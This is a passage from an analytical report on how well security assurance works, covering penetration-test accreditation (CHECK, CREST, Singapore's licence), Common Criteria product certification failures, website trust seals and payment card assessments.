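Two of the seven testers each found one of the two flaws, and the other five found neither. All seven had overwhelmingly positive reviews from earlier customers. The $100 tester had more than 100 good reviews, but the technical details in its report all came from automated tools. Reviews, like brand names, are a weak safeguard for a credence good, because buyers can't easily judge its quality even after they have bought it.

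The two who found something were the only two who claimed the OSCP, which candidates earn by breaking into machines in a practical exam. According to Knowles and colleagues, the CEH exam was then entirely multiple-choice. If finding a flaw were unrelated to the certificate, the two finders would be the two who claimed the OSCP only once in 21 times. This is suggestive at best, because nobody planned the comparison in advance. sophron also took the freelancers' word for their qualifications, and one of the two finders charged far more than anyone else.

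The experiment has other limits. It involved one small form with contrived flaws, and the fees were far below the $1,000 to $100,000 or more that sophron gives as the typical price of a test. The results show how little rigour a buyer may get for $50, but because nobody charging the usual price tested the same form, they don't show how much more an accredited firm would have found.

### What CHECK and CREST enforce

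Britain's main responses to these problems are CHECK and CREST. Singapore has gone further and made it illegal to sell penetration tests without a licence. The table compares the current rules.

| Scheme | Main requirements | Who reviews finished tests | What a firm can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHECK | Qualified and security-cleared staff, a prescribed method and report format | NCSC, by random sampling | Membership, which depends on meeting the standard |
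| CREST | An assessment of the firm's policies and its own methodology, and a signed code of conduct | CREST, when it investigates a complaint | Membership, subject to appeal |
| Singapore's licence | Honesty, due care and certified security of the firm's own systems | The licence conditions include no routine review | The legal right to sell tests |

CHECK covers tests of public bodies and critical national infrastructure. Its standard addresses several of the complaints in the interviews. Firms may use scanners, but they fail the standard if they rely on them heavily without enough interpretation. Testers must also try to exploit weaknesses and recommend a solution for each.

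The scoping rules still let a client narrow the scope by leaving out the old servers, but they go some way towards exposing this to anyone who reads the report. A senior tester must identify what testing would give a full picture of the system's weaknesses. If the client wants a test that the firm knows will not help reveal them, the firm must say so and record both its advice and the client's decision in the report. The report must also list the machines the client excluded and any other restrictions it set. If a client keeps a critical component off limits because a test might disrupt it, the testers must look for another way to assess it, such as checking its software version against lists of known flaws.

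NCSC is one of those readers. According to its *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024), firms must submit their reports on all systems below the SECRET classification, and NCSC randomly samples their work throughout the year. When Knowles and colleagues did their interviews, the government already reviewed CHECK reports, but for its annual audit it asked each firm for two examples that best showed its technical ability. A random sample is a much better test of ordinary work. Under NCSC's older *CHECK Service Provision Guidelines*, officials who had concerns told the firm to correct the problem. They could also monitor the firm more closely and, as a final step, start a dispute process.

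An NCSC official reading a report can spot a raw scanner printout, a missing explanation or a suspiciously small scope but, as in any file review, cannot spot a flaw that the tester overlooked and so left out. Finding such a flaw would take a back-check. CHECK membership also doesn't show that a firm is competent in every kind of work. According to the buyer's guide, NCSC has not assessed any firm's ability to analyse specialist technologies such as industrial equipment.

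NCSC shares the results of its quality reviews only with the testing firm. It also promises never to use the reports to "name and shame" the organisations tested, some of which are uncomfortable about handing them over. That promise should reduce clients' motive to narrow the scope of tests, at least where they fear embarrassment. Secrecy about the testing firms is harder to justify on those grounds, and it prevents a public body choosing between two CHECK members from finding out whose reports NCSC has criticised.

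The government has also changed how it judges individual testers. CHECK used to require specific exams. According to *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications* by The Cyber Scheme, an exam provider, team leaders and members now need professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. Team members without a title became ineligible for CHECK work after 31 March 2026. In evidence to Parliament, The Cyber Scheme (2026) proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to tell people to "have regard to" these titles. Even if Parliament agreed, testers without a title could still work outside CHECK.

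### Accreditation that depends on complaints

CREST serves the wider market, including clients that need tests to satisfy payment card rules. It is a non-profit body that has accredited testing firms since 2006, and by the end of 2021 it had assessed more than 300 worldwide. It also examines individuals at three main levels, which at the time of the interviews called for an estimated 2,500, 6,000 and 10,000 hours of experience.

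A firm that applies for CREST accreditation submits its policies, data handling and testing methodology for assessment, and promises to follow that methodology in every test. It also signs CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024), which requires members to uphold "the intention of the Code as well as the letter". CREST can enforce these promises if it learns that a firm has broken them. Knowles and colleagues found that CREST did not audit members' reports, although two people at one member firm thought it should. Checking private clients' reports raises confidentiality problems that the government can avoid by writing access into its contracts.

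CREST's *Complaints Handling Process* (2025) lets clients and potential clients complain about misconduct by a member firm, and lets CREST open a case itself. Clients should first try to settle the matter with the firm. CREST's head of governance then investigates under the chief executive's supervision, and can demand evidence and interview the firm's staff. The accused firm must agree to the process CREST will use. Most cases should take no more than eight weeks. CREST can remove a firm from membership, and the firm can appeal to CREST's international council.

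Removal would be a serious penalty for a firm whose clients insist on accreditation, but shallow tests are hard to detect. In the earlier example, a one-in-ten chance of exposure required a penalty above 150,000. If only one client in 100 realises that a test was shallow and complains, the penalty must exceed 1.5 million. The complaints most likely to reach CREST concern things clients can see, such as missed deadlines, rude staff or a crashed server. People who rely on a report without having bought the test, such as the client's customers or insurers, cannot use the complaints process.

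CREST keeps the findings confidential too. It may inform relevant third parties if it decides to remove a member, but a warning or an order to improve stays private. Other firms therefore cannot learn from these cases what CREST will punish, and clients cannot tell which firms to avoid.

CREST later tried to define the penetration test itself. *CREST Defensible Penetration Test* (CREST, 2023) describes a test that an accredited firm's qualified staff scope, carry out and formally sign off. The report must list any exclusions, provide a timeline of the testers' main activities, rate each flaw on a common scale and give clients enough information to reproduce it. It must also show the qualifications of everyone involved. These requirements meet many of the demands clients had made in the interviews.

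The specification does not prescribe what to test or how. In its example of a web application, the scope could cover the whole environment or only the part that decides what one function lets users do. Either test can carry the CREST label, as long as the firm has first told the client about the likely vulnerabilities. CREST considered a prescriptive list, but its industry groups decided after hundreds of hours of discussion that systems varied too much. CREST concedes in its document that this leaves room for misunderstandings and for "market failure to continue". CREST has a separate programme with OWASP that defines the work more closely for web and mobile applications.

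CREST defines "defensible" as reasonable assurance that the way a test was done will resist legal challenge. A client that wants to show a court or an insurer that it took proper care has a good reason to buy such a test. For that purpose, it needs a competent process and good records, and it can have both even if the test's scope leaves out the systems most likely to be attacked.

### The NCC Group exam leak

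A leak in August 2020 publicly tested CREST's discipline. Internal documents from NCC Group, a large British testing firm and CREST member, appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data* reported that a GitHub account had also posted CREST's multiple-choice questions with answers. CREST suspended two of its advanced exams for up to a month to review their contents, according to Vumetric's *CREST cancels two UK infosec accreditation exams* (2020), reposted from the technology news site The Register.

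Former NCC employees and the company gave very different accounts of how widespread the misconduct had been. Vumetric's *CREST president Ian Glover to retire after 13 years* (2021), also from The Register, cites numerous former employees who described an internal culture of showing marked copies to exam candidates. NCC said that a small number of employees had broken the rules between about 2012 and 2014. In its response to the investigation, NCC Group (2021) stressed that the activity had not continued after 2014 and that there was no evidence the company had known about or condoned it.

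CREST appointed an investigator from outside the security industry, and NCSC also took part. Muncaster (2021), in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*, reports that the investigator interviewed 22 people in confidence and found 25 files of concern among about 400. CREST concluded that some NCC employees and candidates had breached its code of conduct and non-disclosure agreements on two occasions. One employee had improperly discussed the exams, and another person had made notes based on them. CREST held NCC "vicariously responsible" as their employer. It decided that the case did not meet the threshold for expulsion and instead imposed new security and process requirements.

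Muncaster attributes the leak to NCC employees, but PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021) states that nobody ever established who posted the files.

CREST also found no evidence that any NCC candidate had gained an unfair advantage. PortSwigger reports that there appeared to be no "anomalies" suggesting that candidates had benefited. This finding is more reassuring if the investigators compared candidates who had seen the notes with similar candidates who had not. If they looked only for odd results among NCC's candidates as a group, they might have missed help that many of those candidates had received.

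The investigator's full report might have settled the point, but CREST decided in May 2021 not to publish it. Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021) quotes CREST's explanation that the report contained information obtained in confidence. CREST's reason was fair, because witnesses who had spoken in confidence might have lost their jobs or broken their own agreements. But without the full report, outsiders, including the former employees who disputed NCC's version, had to take the conclusions on trust.

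There was also an argument about who should judge a member. A panel of NCC's industry peers, elected by CREST's members, reviewed the investigator's report and made the recommendations. The chair of CREST's British branch, an NCC director, withdrew from the case. CREST's president, Ian Glover, called the response "entirely proportionate" and pointed out that all members pay the same fee, so no large firm can threaten to withdraw a large contribution. Equal fees remove that source of pressure, but all the members still shared an interest in protecting the reputation of the exams their own staff had passed.

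Brian Honan, a security consultant, told Muncaster that he wanted the industry to be able to censure individuals and companies or force them to stop operating, as other professions can. Many of the people Knowles and colleagues had interviewed also wanted an independent body modelled on those in medicine or law. Support came mostly from managers, while testers feared that such a body might restrict security research.

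### Singapore's licence

Singapore introduced that kind of legal control in 2022. Firms and individuals need a licence to sell penetration tests or to monitor clients' networks for attacks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Consultation Paper on the Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (2025) lists three aims: making sensitive services safer, raising the quality and standing of providers, and reducing the gap between what providers and their customers know. The agency chose these two services because providers have deep access to their clients' systems and could do great damage by abusing it.

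That risk is separate from the risk of a shallow test. Testers should be vetted for honesty, but vetting doesn't show that their tests are thorough. Singapore's rules deal mainly with the first risk. For example, licensees must report any criminal convictions for fraud or dishonesty, and may use what they learn about a client's systems only to provide the service.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore revised its licensing framework after a consultation that drew 17 responses, from small testing firms as well as companies such as Google and Amazon's cloud business. Its *Closing Note to the Consultation on the Licensing Framework* (2026) extends licences from two years to five. Licensees have until 31 December 2026 to obtain either the third tier of the Cyber Trust mark (a national cybersecurity certificate) or its international equivalent, ISO/IEC 27001. The agency dropped a plan to also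 require a data protection certificate after respondents said that penetration testers handle little personal data.

The compulsory certificate covers the people, processes and technology that the licensee uses to deliver its service. It should make a client's test results harder for criminals to steal from the tester. It does not require anyone to watch the tester work, set a practical exam or repeat a test. The agency refused to accept SOC 2, a type of audit report common in the United States, as an alternative because those audits can vary in scope and rigour. Penetration tests vary in the same ways, but the new conditions set no minimum scope or rigour for them.

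A licence could still improve tests indirectly. Its conditions forbid false claims in advertising or providing the service, and require "due care and skill". A firm that sold a scan as a penetration test would probably break the first rule, and one that ignored obvious flaws might break the second. The agency can suspend or revoke a licence, which is a strong penalty because a firm that loses its licence must stop selling tests, whereas a firm expelled from CREST can keep selling them without accreditation. But the agency would normally need a complaint or a tip to discover shallow work, because the conditions don't provide for random sampling of reports or repeat tests.

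Another condition bars licensees from acting where their interests conflict with the customer's. This protects a client that wants accurate findings against a tester more interested in selling it something. It protects outsiders much less when the client and the tester both prefer a shallow test, because then their interests agree.

Entry requirements might also improve quality by driving out the worst testers. The licence fee, 2,500 Singapore dollars over five years for a business and half that for an individual, is too low to do much of this. The new certificate will probably be a bigger obstacle, and respondents warned that it would burden small firms and individuals most. These are not necessarily the worst testers. In the British interviews, the smallest firms were the keenest to meet clients in person, while clients criticised some other firms for relying on questionnaires. The agency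 has promised to study alternative routes for small providers, but insists that all licensees meet the same minimum level of security.

Neither the consultation paper nor the closing note gives figures on whether tests found more flaws after 2022, or how many licensees lost their licences for poor work. Researchers could gather the missing evidence by repeating the freelancer experiment on a larger scale. They could plant realistic flaws in several systems, pay ordinary prices, and compare what licensed testers in Singapore find with what accredited and unaccredited firms find elsewhere.

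## Government-backed evaluation of secure products

Singapore licenses sellers of penetration tests but largely lets them decide how to test. Governments control much more when they certify security products such as firewalls, bank-card chips and operating systems. They approve the laboratories, endorse a detailed standard and review each laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. If unvetted assessors and vague methods were the main causes of shallow work, these certificates should be among the most reliable in assurance.

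### From government staff to commercial laboratories

The first formal scheme grew out of a 1970 report to the US Department of Defense on protecting classified information in shared computers. The report recommended that experts working for the agency responsible for a system test it for as long as the agency saw fit. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) says the resulting 1980s standard, known as the Orange Book, followed that advice. National Security Agency staff evaluated the products, so the assessors worked for a government that would suffer if they missed a flaw.

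Taking the choice of assessor away from vendors did not by itself make the certificates useful. A workshop report from the National Academies Press gives the Orange Book as an example of certification with "at best, mixed outcomes". One panelist recalled that systems received a rating called C2 and "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't". *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's catalogue of what goes wrong in evaluations, cites complaints in retrospectives that the process was too slow for the pace of new products and that customers ran different configurations from the approved ones.

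The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book and several other standards around 2000. The vendor now chooses a government-approved commercial laboratory and pays it to examine the product. The laboratory reports to a national scheme, which reviews the work and decides whether to issue a certificate. More than 30 countries recognise the certificates. An evaluation can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

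### High levels for narrow targets

A Common Criteria evaluation covers only the target of evaluation, which is the part of a product that the vendor chooses to have evaluated. The vendor also lists claims about that part, and the laboratory checks only those claims. A protection profile is a ready-made set of requirements for a category of products, such as smart cards. The assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how much evidence the vendor must supply and how closely the laboratory must examine it. Most certified products are rated EAL4+, according to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022). The plus sign means the product met some requirements beyond those of level 4.

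Suppose a vendor sells a firewall that customers manage through a web page. The vendor narrows the scope by putting the traffic filter inside the evaluation boundary, leaving the web page outside, and stating an assumption that only trusted staff can reach the page. An honest laboratory can then examine the filter closely and award EAL4+, and the firewall can receive a government certificate even if the web page accepts a blank password.

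Real evaluations have made similar assumptions. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect anything to its local network. It also cites a study of a version of Windows that earned EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile.

Murdoch and colleagues give an example from FIPS 140, a related US standard for encryption equipment. The IBM 4758, a device that protects banks' encryption keys, reached the standard's highest level after a stringent evaluation of its hardware and core software. The evaluation did not cover the program that enforced the banks' rules on who could use the keys, and researchers later found a way to extract keys through that program.

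A wide boundary also causes problems. A vendor that includes another company's software in the target may be unable to produce the design documents the laboratory needs, and Patel describes evaluations that stalled for this reason. Many exclusions are reasonable on their own. But Patel observes that buyers rarely check where the boundary lies, so a vendor loses little by drawing it narrowly.

### Two certified payment terminals

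In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two of the most widely used card terminals in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Both had passed Visa's security evaluation. To pass, a terminal had to meet at least one of four conditions: defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000, or adding a device to steal PINs would cost more than $25,000, take more than ten hours, or be detectable.

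Neither terminal met any of the four criteria. The researchers bought the terminals online for under $20 each. Both protected the banks' own secrets fairly well, but with practice the researchers could get customers' card details and PINs within minutes. They repeated the attack on a terminal in a London shop for a BBC programme.

In November 2007, the researchers notified the organisations involved, and they later asked how the terminals had passed. Drimer and colleagues' companion web page, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, records the replies.

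| Organisation | Role | Response |
|---|---|---|
| APACS | British banks' trade association, which had approved the Ingenico terminal | Would not name the laboratory, release its report or withdraw the approval |
| Visa | Had approved both terminals | Did not answer the questions |
| GCHQ | British government body responsible for the Common Criteria | Had no knowledge of the Ingenico terminal |
| Verifone | Maker of the Dione terminal | Would not name the evaluator or release the report |
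| Ingenico | Maker of the other terminal | Did not reply |

GCHQ's answer changes what the case shows. The 2008 paper presented the Ingenico terminal as a failure of the Common Criteria, but Murdoch and colleagues later explained that the terminal had not completed the process. An approved laboratory had evaluated it for APACS, but no government body had reviewed the work. APACS called such terminals "Common Criteria evaluated" instead of "certified", a distinction few shopkeepers would have noticed. The case therefore provides little evidence about laboratories under government review. It shows how easily a trade body could use a scheme's name without its main safeguard, and GCHQ appeared uninterested in stopping this.

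Drimer and colleagues also blamed the design process. An industry insider told them that the individual parts of a similar product met or exceeded best practice, but nobody had told the designers how the parts fitted together. The core specifications for chip cards ran to 726 pages, with 2,126 more on testing, and none of them set out the security of the whole system. That may explain how the flaws arose, but it does not excuse the evaluators, because the terminals failed explicit requirements for the finished product.

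### Chips that passed dozens of evaluations

Secure chips go through some of the most demanding Common Criteria evaluations, but researchers have found two serious flaws in software that the German chipmaker Infineon supplied with its chips.

The first, known as ROCA, became public in 2017. Infineon's software generated encryption keys in a way that let someone with only the public half of a key work out the secret half. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, the paper that revealed it, reports that the code dated from 2012 or earlier and was in identity cards, passports and other products certified to EAL5+. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, Germany's federal security office had certified the function, and nobody had discovered a weakness during certification.

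Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 others that referred to them. Such a reference often means that one product contains the other, so the products behind those 119 certificates would need to be checked before being counted as failed evaluations. Even governments struggled to trace the flaw. An Austrian organisation sent a warning to all EU members in June 2017, but it named different products. Estonia did not learn that its own identity cards were vulnerable until September, shortly before municipal elections in which citizens could use the cards to vote online.

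*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) revealed a second flaw, which lets someone with specialised equipment and physical access to a chip copy a secret key from it. The flaw affected the YubiKey 5, a popular device for logging in to websites, and probably every Infineon security chip that used the company's encryption software. It went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. Most of the chips cannot receive new encryption software, so they will remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

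If each of 80 evaluations had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would be less than 2 per cent (0.95 to the power of 80). Either the chance per evaluation was much lower than 5 per cent, or the evaluations largely repeated one another. Repetition seems likely, because Janovsky and colleagues report that the same laboratory usually handles both a product's certification and its later re-evaluations, and that confidentiality prevents others from replicating the work. Eighty evaluations of closely related software may therefore have included only a few in which a new method or a new evaluator could have found the flaw.

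The laboratories could also read the source code, which Roche could not. But Roche worked on the problem on and off for more than two years and at one point declared the project closed. A laboratory with a fixed fee and a waiting client could hardly do the same.

### What a certificate can fairly promise

Schubert (2017), in *ROCA*, a blog post for the security company RSA, defended the certifiers by arguing that a certificate covers only what the target of evaluation states, and that the evaluation had never covered the security of Infineon's shortcut for generating keys. The general point is correct, as the network camera illustrates, but it is less convincing as a defence of this certificate, because Schubert was not sure of having looked up the right chip and Infineon itself described the function as certified. Patel adds that evaluations at these levels do claim to cover highly capable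 attackers.

A better defence is that both flaws were new to science. The ROCA attack required extending a known mathematical method. Specialists had considered the type of calculation involved in EUCLEAK safe, and Roche knew of no earlier attack on it. A laboratory that competently tried every published attack would have missed both flaws, though this defence does not apply to the payment terminals.

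Smart cards are also the strongest case for the system's defenders, because highly skilled staff at specialised laboratories test them. Roche, whose company tests secure chips, still advises people to keep using a vulnerable one rather than switch to a product with no secure chip, which is the relevant comparison for most buyers. Evidence that smart cards improved as the laboratories gained experience would be more persuasive, but the public record is too thin to provide it. Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct flaws in certified smart cards, but the industry does not routinely report its flaws to the public database they used, so the low count is weak evidence that the cards are secure.

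### Known vulnerabilities in 5,356 certificates

The data are better for other products. Janovsky and colleagues collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and automatically matched them to the US National Vulnerability Database. They found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates (5 per cent) and 274 of the archived ones (7 per cent).

These percentages are probably too low. The program could match only 684 certificates to a product in the database, and it would have counted the rest as clean even if their products had flaws. Other errors would have raised the percentages. About one match in ten was wrong, and the program counted flaws anywhere in a product, including parts that the vendor had left outside the target.

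Fifty-nine per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. An evaluator could not have looked those up, though a good one might have discovered some of them. The other 41 per cent were already public, and the certificates usually don't show whether the vendor had fixed them. In one case, the vendor did not fix three such vulnerabilities until an update three years after certification.

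The researchers also tested whether a product's assurance level correlated with its vulnerabilities. A negative correlation means that products with higher levels tended to have fewer or less severe vulnerabilities.

| Measure of scrutiny | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with their average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Depth of vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |

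Products that received more scrutiny had vulnerabilities that were less severe but almost as numerous. Evaluation may not have caused even the difference in severity. A vendor willing to pay for a high level of certification may already write software more carefully, and simple products are easier both to secure and to certify at a high level.

### Where approval and a standard fell short

Patel's account suggests that Common Criteria laboratories do test products, so the common complaint that they check documents instead is only partly fair. Evaluators set up the product from the vendor's instructions, send it faulty data and watch how it responds. If a vendor claims twelve encryption options and the product offers nine, the prescribed tests will catch the discrepancy.

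No standard can prescribe the discovery of an unknown flaw. In the American evaluations that Patel describes, the laboratory searches public sources for known weaknesses and then tries to exploit what it finds, assuming an attacker with limited time and ordinary equipment. Anything beyond that depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. The client-pays model can do the most harm in this part of the work, because a laboratory can cut it back and still complete every required step. Patel worked at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and had less direct experience of this part than of the prescribed tests.

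Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complained that those standards lost them business. Government approval was supposed to prevent this, because a laboratory that did poor work could lose its licence. As of 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost one. Government reviewers also mostly saw what the laboratory chose to record, so they faced the same difficulty as an official reading a penetration tester's report.

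Outsiders can check even less, because the laboratory's full technical report stays secret. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 certificate updates for products in which vulnerabilities had emerged. In several, a vulnerability was dismissed as outside the target, and the reasons appeared only in an unpublished document. In another, a vulnerable feature stayed in the product, and the instructions were changed to keep it switched off.

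The people who lost money through these failures usually had no say in the evaluation. When British cardholders disputed a withdrawal, banks cited the certification of their systems as evidence against the cardholder, often without disclosing the report. Large buyers had more power. In 2006 Shell withdrew card terminals from its British petrol stations after a fraud, and the supplier later sold its terminal business. But Drimer and colleagues note that two manufacturers soon dominated the market and that many banks offered shops only one make, so most shops could not follow Shell's example.

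### Common profiles and the European scheme

The United States has since abandoned assurance levels. Every product in a category must now match the same protection profile exactly, and a 2022 revision added this approach to the international standard. A firewall vendor can no longer write its own list of easy claims, and buyers can compare one certified firewall with another. But evaluations are less deep, because a profile has to suit every product in its category. Patel found that testing became less thorough wherever a product made a requirement hard to test. Many other countries still use the levels.

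The European Union replaced its members' national schemes with a single one, the EUCC, which began issuing certificates in 2025 under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). The scheme requires certificate holders to handle and disclose vulnerabilities, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has published guidance on these duties for vendors and laboratories. Certification bodies also assess one another's work, which brings in reviewers whom the vendor did not choose. However, bodies that judge each other have some reason to be lenient, and they must repeat some of a laboratory's tests to find flaws it missed.

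Under an amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a certified product may need reassessment if new threats emerge, even if the product has not changed. If it fails, the certification body should withdraw its certificate. Murdoch and colleagues had proposed something similar for payment terminals after APACS did not withdraw its approval. After withdrawing a certificate, the certification body may issue a new one with a different scope, so a vendor might keep its product certified by excluding the weak part from the scope.

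Vendors still choose and pay the laboratory, and they can use one in another member state, so it is important that every country approves laboratories equally strictly. European Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, held a workshop in April 2026 because its members still differed, two years after the regulation, over how to accredit laboratories.

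## Trust seals, payment card assessors and SOC 2 reports

The Common Criteria schemes certify products, but companies also buy certificates about themselves, usually to persuade people to trust them with card numbers, email addresses or business data. Anyone can issue a trust seal for websites. For card payments, an industry council decides which firms may assess shops' security. SOC 2 reports, which American software suppliers show to their customers, have the strictest rule about who can issue them, because state law lets only licensed accountants sign them.

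### Half a million websites and two seals

A trust seal is a badge that a website displays, often beside a registration or payment form, to show that an outside organisation has approved the site. The two best-known issuers in the 2000s were TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, which belonged to the Better Business Bureau. TRUSTe charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year, and BBBOnLine charged up to $7,000.

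Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether certified sites deserved more trust than others, using a sample of about half a million of the most popular websites. Data on each site's behaviour came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave every web form its own email address and counted the messages each address received. It also used a virtual computer to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Other checks covered scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman classed a site as untrustworthy if SiteAdvisor rated it unfavourably.

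| Seal | Certified sites in the sample | Untrustworthy | Rate | Rate among sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A visitor who saw a TRUSTe seal therefore had reason to be slightly more suspicious of the site. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe had certified 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy sites in the sample and 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy ones.

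TRUSTe's members still did significantly worse when Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or email sign-up forms. This addresses the objection that TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways than a plain page.

The evidence in favour of BBBOnLine is weaker. At the ordinary rate, about seven of its 287 sites would have been untrustworthy, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7 per cent of the time. Edelman writes that the advantage held among complex sites too, but the figure for those sites in the paper's table is negative and not statistically significant.

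TRUSTe disputed the method, calling SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. It also said that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer in its programme. The objection to the method had some merit, because TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could send people hundreds a week and still comply. The study therefore measures whether visitors could learn from the seal what they probably wanted to know, rather than how well TRUSTe applied its own rules. Edelman's test seems fair as a measure of what visitors could learn. Edelman disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

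### Why a lax seal attracts worse applicants

In the lemons argument, good sellers leave the market because buyers can't recognise them. A seal is meant to help buyers recognise good sellers, but if it is easy to get, the least trustworthy sites can benefit most from having it.

In an invented example, a seal costs 5,000 a year. It would add only 2,000 to the profits of a famous shop, because visitors already trust the shop. An unknown site that sells its visitors' email addresses would make another 20,000 from the extra registrations. If the issuer accepts everyone, the unknown site buys the seal and the famous shop does not. If the issuer instead charges for each application, whatever the result, and a real check rejects nine in ten such sites, applying would bring the unknown site only 2,000 on average. The fee would still be 5,000, so the site would not apply.

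TRUSTe had little reason to run such a check. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, a plain-language summary of the research, points out that tough rules are unlikely when issuers earn a fee for each certificate and nothing for turning an applicant away. Edelman reports that TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required any member to change anything. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own requirements.

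If the TRUSTe seal was uninformative, visitors should eventually have learned to ignore it, and sites should have stopped paying for it. Edelman attributes its survival to visitors who learn slowly or not at all. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies that wanted to head off regulation, and later members could benefit from the reputation those companies had built. The membership lists are consistent with this account, since none of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 members in January 2006. However, Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, because nobody had tested them at the time.

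BBBOnLine took a stricter approach but did not dominate the market. It had a backlog of applications and had issued only 631 privacy certificates before it closed the programme to new applicants.

### ControlScan, TRUSTe and the law on deception

No regulator licensed trust seal issuers, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010) accused ControlScan, a seal company, of often doing little or no checking.

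| ControlScan seal | What visitors could read | What ControlScan did, according to the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Business Background Reviewed | Their personal information was safe with the site | Checked the company's address, ownership and domain registration |
| Registered Member | The site was working towards the payment card security standard | Gave the seal to sites that had failed a security scan, without checking whether they were fixing the problem |
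| Privacy Protected | ControlScan had reviewed the site's privacy statement and practices | Gave the seal to sites that had posted a privacy policy, without reviewing their practices |
| Privacy Reviewed | ControlScan reviewed the privacy policies of companies in the programme | Gave the seal to sites that had no privacy policy |

ControlScan gave two of these seals to sites that had failed to qualify for a better one. The substitutes had a ribbon or a shield on them, and few shoppers would have known that they meant the site had failed. Every seal also displayed the current date, although ControlScan scanned some sites only weekly and never checked others again.

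ControlScan settled, which under FTC practice is not an admission that it broke the law. The settlement barred further misrepresentations and required the company to have its seals taken down. The FTC suspended a $750,000 judgment because ControlScan could not pay it, and the founder gave up $102,000.

TRUSTe had told the public that it recertified every member each year. In 2014, the FTC alleged that it had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients go on describing it as a non-profit after it became a commercial company in 2008. TRUSTe paid $200,000, which is less than $200 for each missed check. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, also prohibited TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process. This was a much stronger deterrent, because each later violation could cost up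 to $16,000.

In both cases, companies were punished for breaking promises, and neither case set a minimum amount of testing. A seal company that openly said it checked nothing would have faced little risk under this law. A company could also have avoided TRUSTe's main offence by promising a check every five years instead of every year.

New York went further in 2017. TRUSTe also ran an FTC-approved programme through which websites could show that they complied with the federal law on children's privacy. According to the law firm Hunton, the state's attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan "most or all" of the children's pages on 32 customers' websites for tracking software, although those pages mattered most. In the other cases of scope narrowing, the client left out the risky parts, but here the assessor did. InfoLawGroup's *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor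 Program* (2017) adds that TRUSTe had accepted clients' word that their trackers were lawful. Under the settlement, TRUSTe paid $100,000 and agreed to scan a substantial portion of its clients' sites.

### Payment cards and the assessor's snapshot

The payment card standard named on ControlScan's "Registered Member" seal has stronger backing. Visa, Mastercard and the other large card brands require everyone who handles card numbers to follow it, mainly through contracts. These bind the banks that process card payments, which in turn bind the shops. A shop that ignores the standard may have to pay charges to its bank or, in the worst case, stop taking cards.

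Small shops usually assess themselves with a questionnaire. Large ones need a yearly assessment, often by a Qualified Security Assessor, a firm approved by the council that the card brands set up to run the standard. The shop still chooses and pays the assessor. If a firm does poor work, the council can withdraw its approval or put it into remediation, a kind of probation shown on the council's public list. Customers can therefore see when an assessor is in remediation, whereas CREST's warnings to penetration testers are confidential.

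Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for American shops, passed an assessment by the security firm Trustwave in April 2008. In January 2009 it announced that intruders had been stealing card data from its network. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and about two months later thieves began stealing the details of some 40 million cards from its tills.

Two banks sued Target and Trustwave in March 2014 but dropped the case within weeks, so no court decided whether anyone had been careless. Trustwave denied monitoring Target's network or taking over its security duties. Two of Heartland's insurers sued Trustwave for about $30 million in 2018, a decade after the assessment. Even a successful claim this late gives the staff doing this year's assessments little reason to take more care.

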